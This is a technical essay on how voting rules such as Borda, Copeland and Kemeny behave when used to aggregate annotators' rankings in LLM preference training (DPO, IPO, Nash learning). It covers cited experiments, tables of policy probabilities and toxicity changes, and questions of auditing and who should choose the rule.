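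The results only weakly support Freedman's suggestion that the rule may matter more when jurors are diverse. Rankings by 20th-century jurors were almost uncorrelated, at 0.08 to 0.09 on average, yet the four rules agreed on all three questions. Both times the rules split on a single-century jury, the jurors were from the 21st century, and their rankings had correlations of 0.40 and 0.49. The choice of jurors mattered more than the choice of rule. Under every rule, replacing one century's jury with another's changed the winner in eight of nine comparisons, although Freedman had designed the centuries to differ.

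Evidence from real voters mostly concerns elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all select the Condorcet winner when there is one, so they can differ from one another only in the remaining cases, whereas Borda can differ from them in any case. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025), 419 of 421 American elections had a Condorcet winner. Instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in 1.1% of them, and every variant of Borda failed more often.

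*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if annotators rank responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. But real rankings are less random. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphic designs, cycles were no more common than the 21% expected from random rankings on any of its nine criteria. *TASTE* concludes that the designers don't form factions, but rare cycles can't establish that. If the designers split into two camps that each agree internally, the larger camp wins every contest, so no cycle can occur.

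Nobody appears to have published how often Borda, Copeland and Kemeny pick different responses when applied to real annotators' rankings. CoVal's 1,399 profiles, each with four responses and about 17 voters, would be enough to calculate this.

In two other comparisons, the rules differ consistently in one and agree in the other. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) measures how far a chosen statement is from one that no group could block if each group's blocking power matched its size. Among the standard rules, Borda came closest, followed by Schulze's rule (which is based on majority margins), instant runoff and plurality, and this order held across topics and on real data from PrefLib. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares five versions of a small Llama model, one untrained and the others trained on differently selected or weighted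 annotators. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the Bradley–Terry model all rank the five versions in the same order, since the choice of rule hardly matters when each option is clearly better than the next.

### Score sizes decide how far the policy moves

Even when a reward model ranks responses exactly as intended, that ranking doesn't determine the policy. The policy stage multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), which depends on the size of the scores, whereas a voting rule specifies only their order. The two reward models below both rank the five voters' alternatives C, A, B, as Kemeny's rule does. The starting probabilities are equal and β is 10, which corresponds to DPO's default setting.

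| Scores for C, A, B | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% |
| 1.0, 0.1, 0 | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The first policy gives A's supporters their preferred answer about a quarter of the time, and the second almost never does. To control this, a developer has to specify the gaps as well as the rule.

The result also depends on the starting model. As Halpern and colleagues show, under the logistic loss the response with the most Borda points has the largest ratio of new to old probability, but its new probability can still be small. On the CoVal prompt where Qwen2.5-7B gave one response a probability of 96%, it gave another about 0.00000002%. At β = 10, the second response would need a score 2.25 higher than the first's to become equally likely. If those were the only two responses, about 90% of voters would have to prefer the second.

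With complete rankings, DPO's implied scores follow Borda's order, so people often describe it as Borda voting. However, its probabilities can still move against a new voter's preference. Under Borda, a new voter who ranks response b first adds more points to b than to any other response. Holliday and colleagues found a CoVal prompt where adding such a voter cuts b's probability under DPO from 87% to 27%, with Mistral-Nemo as the starting model. Although b's lead in Borda points grows, the fitted score gap shifts towards a rival, and the policy stage magnifies the shift.

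They looked for such cases and for the reverse, where a voter who ranks a response last makes it more likely. At DPO's default setting, these cases occurred in 14–20% of the profiles in which a single voter could change a probability by at least one percentage point. Depending on the settings, between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 profiles met that condition. With equal starting probabilities, the effect was negligible.

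A developer who wants gaps that match the Borda points can get them by changing the loss. Holliday and colleagues prove that, on complete rankings, the optimum of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential. The exponent is the response's Borda points divided by a constant times the number of voters times the number of responses. Each new voter therefore reduces the weight of everyone else's points, so a voter who ranks b first can still make b less likely if they rank b's main rival higher than the others do. A variant that Holliday and colleagues call Borda-IPO fixes the weight of each point in advance, so such a voter can never make b less likely.

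### Does the rule survive training?

Holliday and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo on CoVal profiles and compared the results with the formulas. After DPO, the models' probabilities were very close to the predictions, and nearly all the predicted anomalies appeared. After Nash learning, the results matched the predictions well overall, with some extreme outliers. In those cases, the theory assigns nearly all the probability to a popular response that the starting model almost never produces, but training moved towards another response that was more likely at the start. Changing the training settings did not solve this.

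This and the colour experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* are the best evidence so far that a language model trained with a voting rule can learn to follow it. Both measured only answers that people had voted on, so it remains open whether a model also follows the rule on new prompts.

Training in stages causes another problem for Nash learning. Suppose a developer trains on one group of voters and then, starting from the resulting model, on a second group. The order of the groups makes no difference under DPO's formula, but under Nash learning it can change which response the final policy favors. On one CoVal prompt, the final policy puts almost all its probability on one response in one order and on a different response in the other. At a penalty of 0.01, at least 18–21% of the CoVal profiles can be split so that the order matters, and in a typical case among those examined,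 changing the order moves more than a third of the probability.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared, on a larger scale, ways of merging conflicting ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts, with about three raters per response. They used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, merged in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers.

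| How the ratings were merged | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating per response | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

How ratings are merged clearly affects the trained models. By comparison, training on women's ratings instead of men's changed toxicity by only 0.035. But the merging methods also produce datasets of different sizes. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings for 1,761 responses, while raters were unanimous on only about 15% of responses. Comparing averages with majorities is fairer, although three raters using a five-point scale often produce no majority. Lowering toxicity is also a different goal from following the raters' collective judgment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trained models preserve any particular voting rule.

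No one has yet tested the smooth losses directly. Nishimori and colleagues trained language models with the smooth Kemeny loss, but their aim was to cope with wrong labels, so they did not check whether the models favoured Kemeny's winner. A suitable test would use real annotators' rankings for which Borda and Kemeny give different results, and measure the models' answers to new prompts.

### What training adds to a vote at inference

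Freedman's pipeline works without any of this training. The operator can change the rule for the next request, even to instant runoff, and can keep the jury up to date by adding new people. Freedman proves that if the population's values drift by at most δ per period, a jury drawn equally from the last ω periods is out of date by at most (ω − 1)δ/2 on average, not counting sampling and estimation errors. For five periods, that is 2δ.

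However, no rule can elect the answer people would like best if the language model never proposes it. With ten candidates, the system also has to write ten answers to show one. Training the model on the vote's results addresses both problems, because the model learns to propose the winning kind of answer on its first attempt. Reinforcement learning can use a hard vote as the reward, so the rule needs to be smooth only if the jurors' models also have to learn, or if the developer has only anonymous comparisons and must put the rule into the loss.

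### Mixing two losses

A developer who can't decide between Borda and Kemeny could minimise a weighted sum, with weight w on the smooth Kemeny loss and 1 − w on the logistic loss. The value of w means little by itself, because its effect also depends on τ. When the sum is minimised numerically for the five voters, the winner changes from A to C at a weight of about 79% if τ = 1, but at only 7% as τ approaches zero. The second threshold is so low because the logistic loss is nearly the same for both winners, while a sharp Kemeny loss counts one full extra disagreement when A is first.

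A sharp Kemeny term also lets C win by a small margin, which is useful. With equal weights and τ = 0.01, C leads A by only about 0.05, so at β = 10 the policy prefers C by 1.7 to 1 instead of by thousands to one. The Kemeny term sets the order, and the logistic loss keeps the gap small. But the size of the lead depends on τ rather than on the vote. Training could also fail to find this solution, because if A is already ahead by 0.31, as it is under the logistic loss alone, the Kemeny term has almost no gradient to reduce that lead.

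With free scores, the mixture satisfies Pareto optimality, because if every voter prefers a to b but b has the higher score, swapping the two scores lowers both losses. The mixture loses Kemeny's guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first, since A wins at low weights without being the Condorcet winner.

Developers can also mix criteria instead of rules. When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when they trained on toxicity alone. Emotional awareness was no better than in models trained on either criterion separately.

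### Can an outsider check the rule?

A hard vote is easy to check if the operator publishes the ballots, because anyone can recount them. The ballots are harder to verify because fitted models cast them. In Freedman's simulation, the fitted jurors ordered 86–91% of pairs as the true jurors would, even though the true preferences had exactly the form that the models assume. Real people's preferences are unlikely to match that form exactly. An auditor would also want to know how the language model produced the list of candidates.

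An auditor can't identify the voting rule from a model trained with a voting loss alone. Two groups with different Condorcet winners can produce identical scores, and different rules often elect the same response. The auditor therefore also needs the comparisons, the number of times annotators saw each pair, the loss with all its settings, and the starting model. The auditor can then calculate the expected policy and compare it with the trained one, as Holliday and colleagues did. They checked their mathematical results with the proof assistant Lean.

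An easier test would be to run the training pipeline on profiles with known winners. The five-voter profile distinguishes Borda, which elects A, from Kemeny and Copeland, which elect C. The twenty-voter profile distinguishes Copeland, which elects A, from Kemeny and Borda, which elect E. A developer could publish both results without releasing any private data. The test would show whether a loss implements a different rule from the one it is named after, but it would not prove that the model follows the rule on every prompt.

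### Who should choose the rule?

The main argument for an explicit rule is that people can object to it. Nobody outside a company can dispute a compromise that emerges from a default loss and an arbitrary sample of responses. Once the company announces that it uses Borda, critics can work out who loses under Borda and argue for a different rule. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that social choice theory in general brings the value judgments in training into the open.

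However, a named rule can suggest more precision than the system has. The statement "We use Copeland's rule" seems to guarantee that rule's result, but the smooth Copeland loss computes something different. Even when the rule is implemented correctly, the result depends on the choice of annotators, candidate responses and score sizes, any of which can change it more than the choice of rule does. Freedman warns that if developers make such choices without public input, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative outcomes".

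This is a reason to publish more than the name of the rule. Keeping the rule implicit would hardly help, because a default loss depends on all the same choices and gives critics even less to examine.

Experts can't settle which voting rule to use by counting the axioms each one violates. Holliday and colleagues describe two reactions to a rule that sometimes penalises a response for gaining support. Some people consider this serious only if it happens often. Others think it shows that the rule picks winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its other results. Data on how often the problem occurs could therefore persuade only the first group.

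A developer could instead let the people whose judgments are being combined choose the rule. A vote on the rule would itself need a rule, but the developer can ask about concrete cases. People who have never heard of Borda can say whether A or C should win among the five voters, and whether their view changes when the prompt asks for a poem instead of a political opinion. Whoever chooses the rule should do so before seeing the results. In Freedman's four split cases, an operator who saw all the winners first could pick the answer they preferred and then defend it by citing a respectable voting rule.
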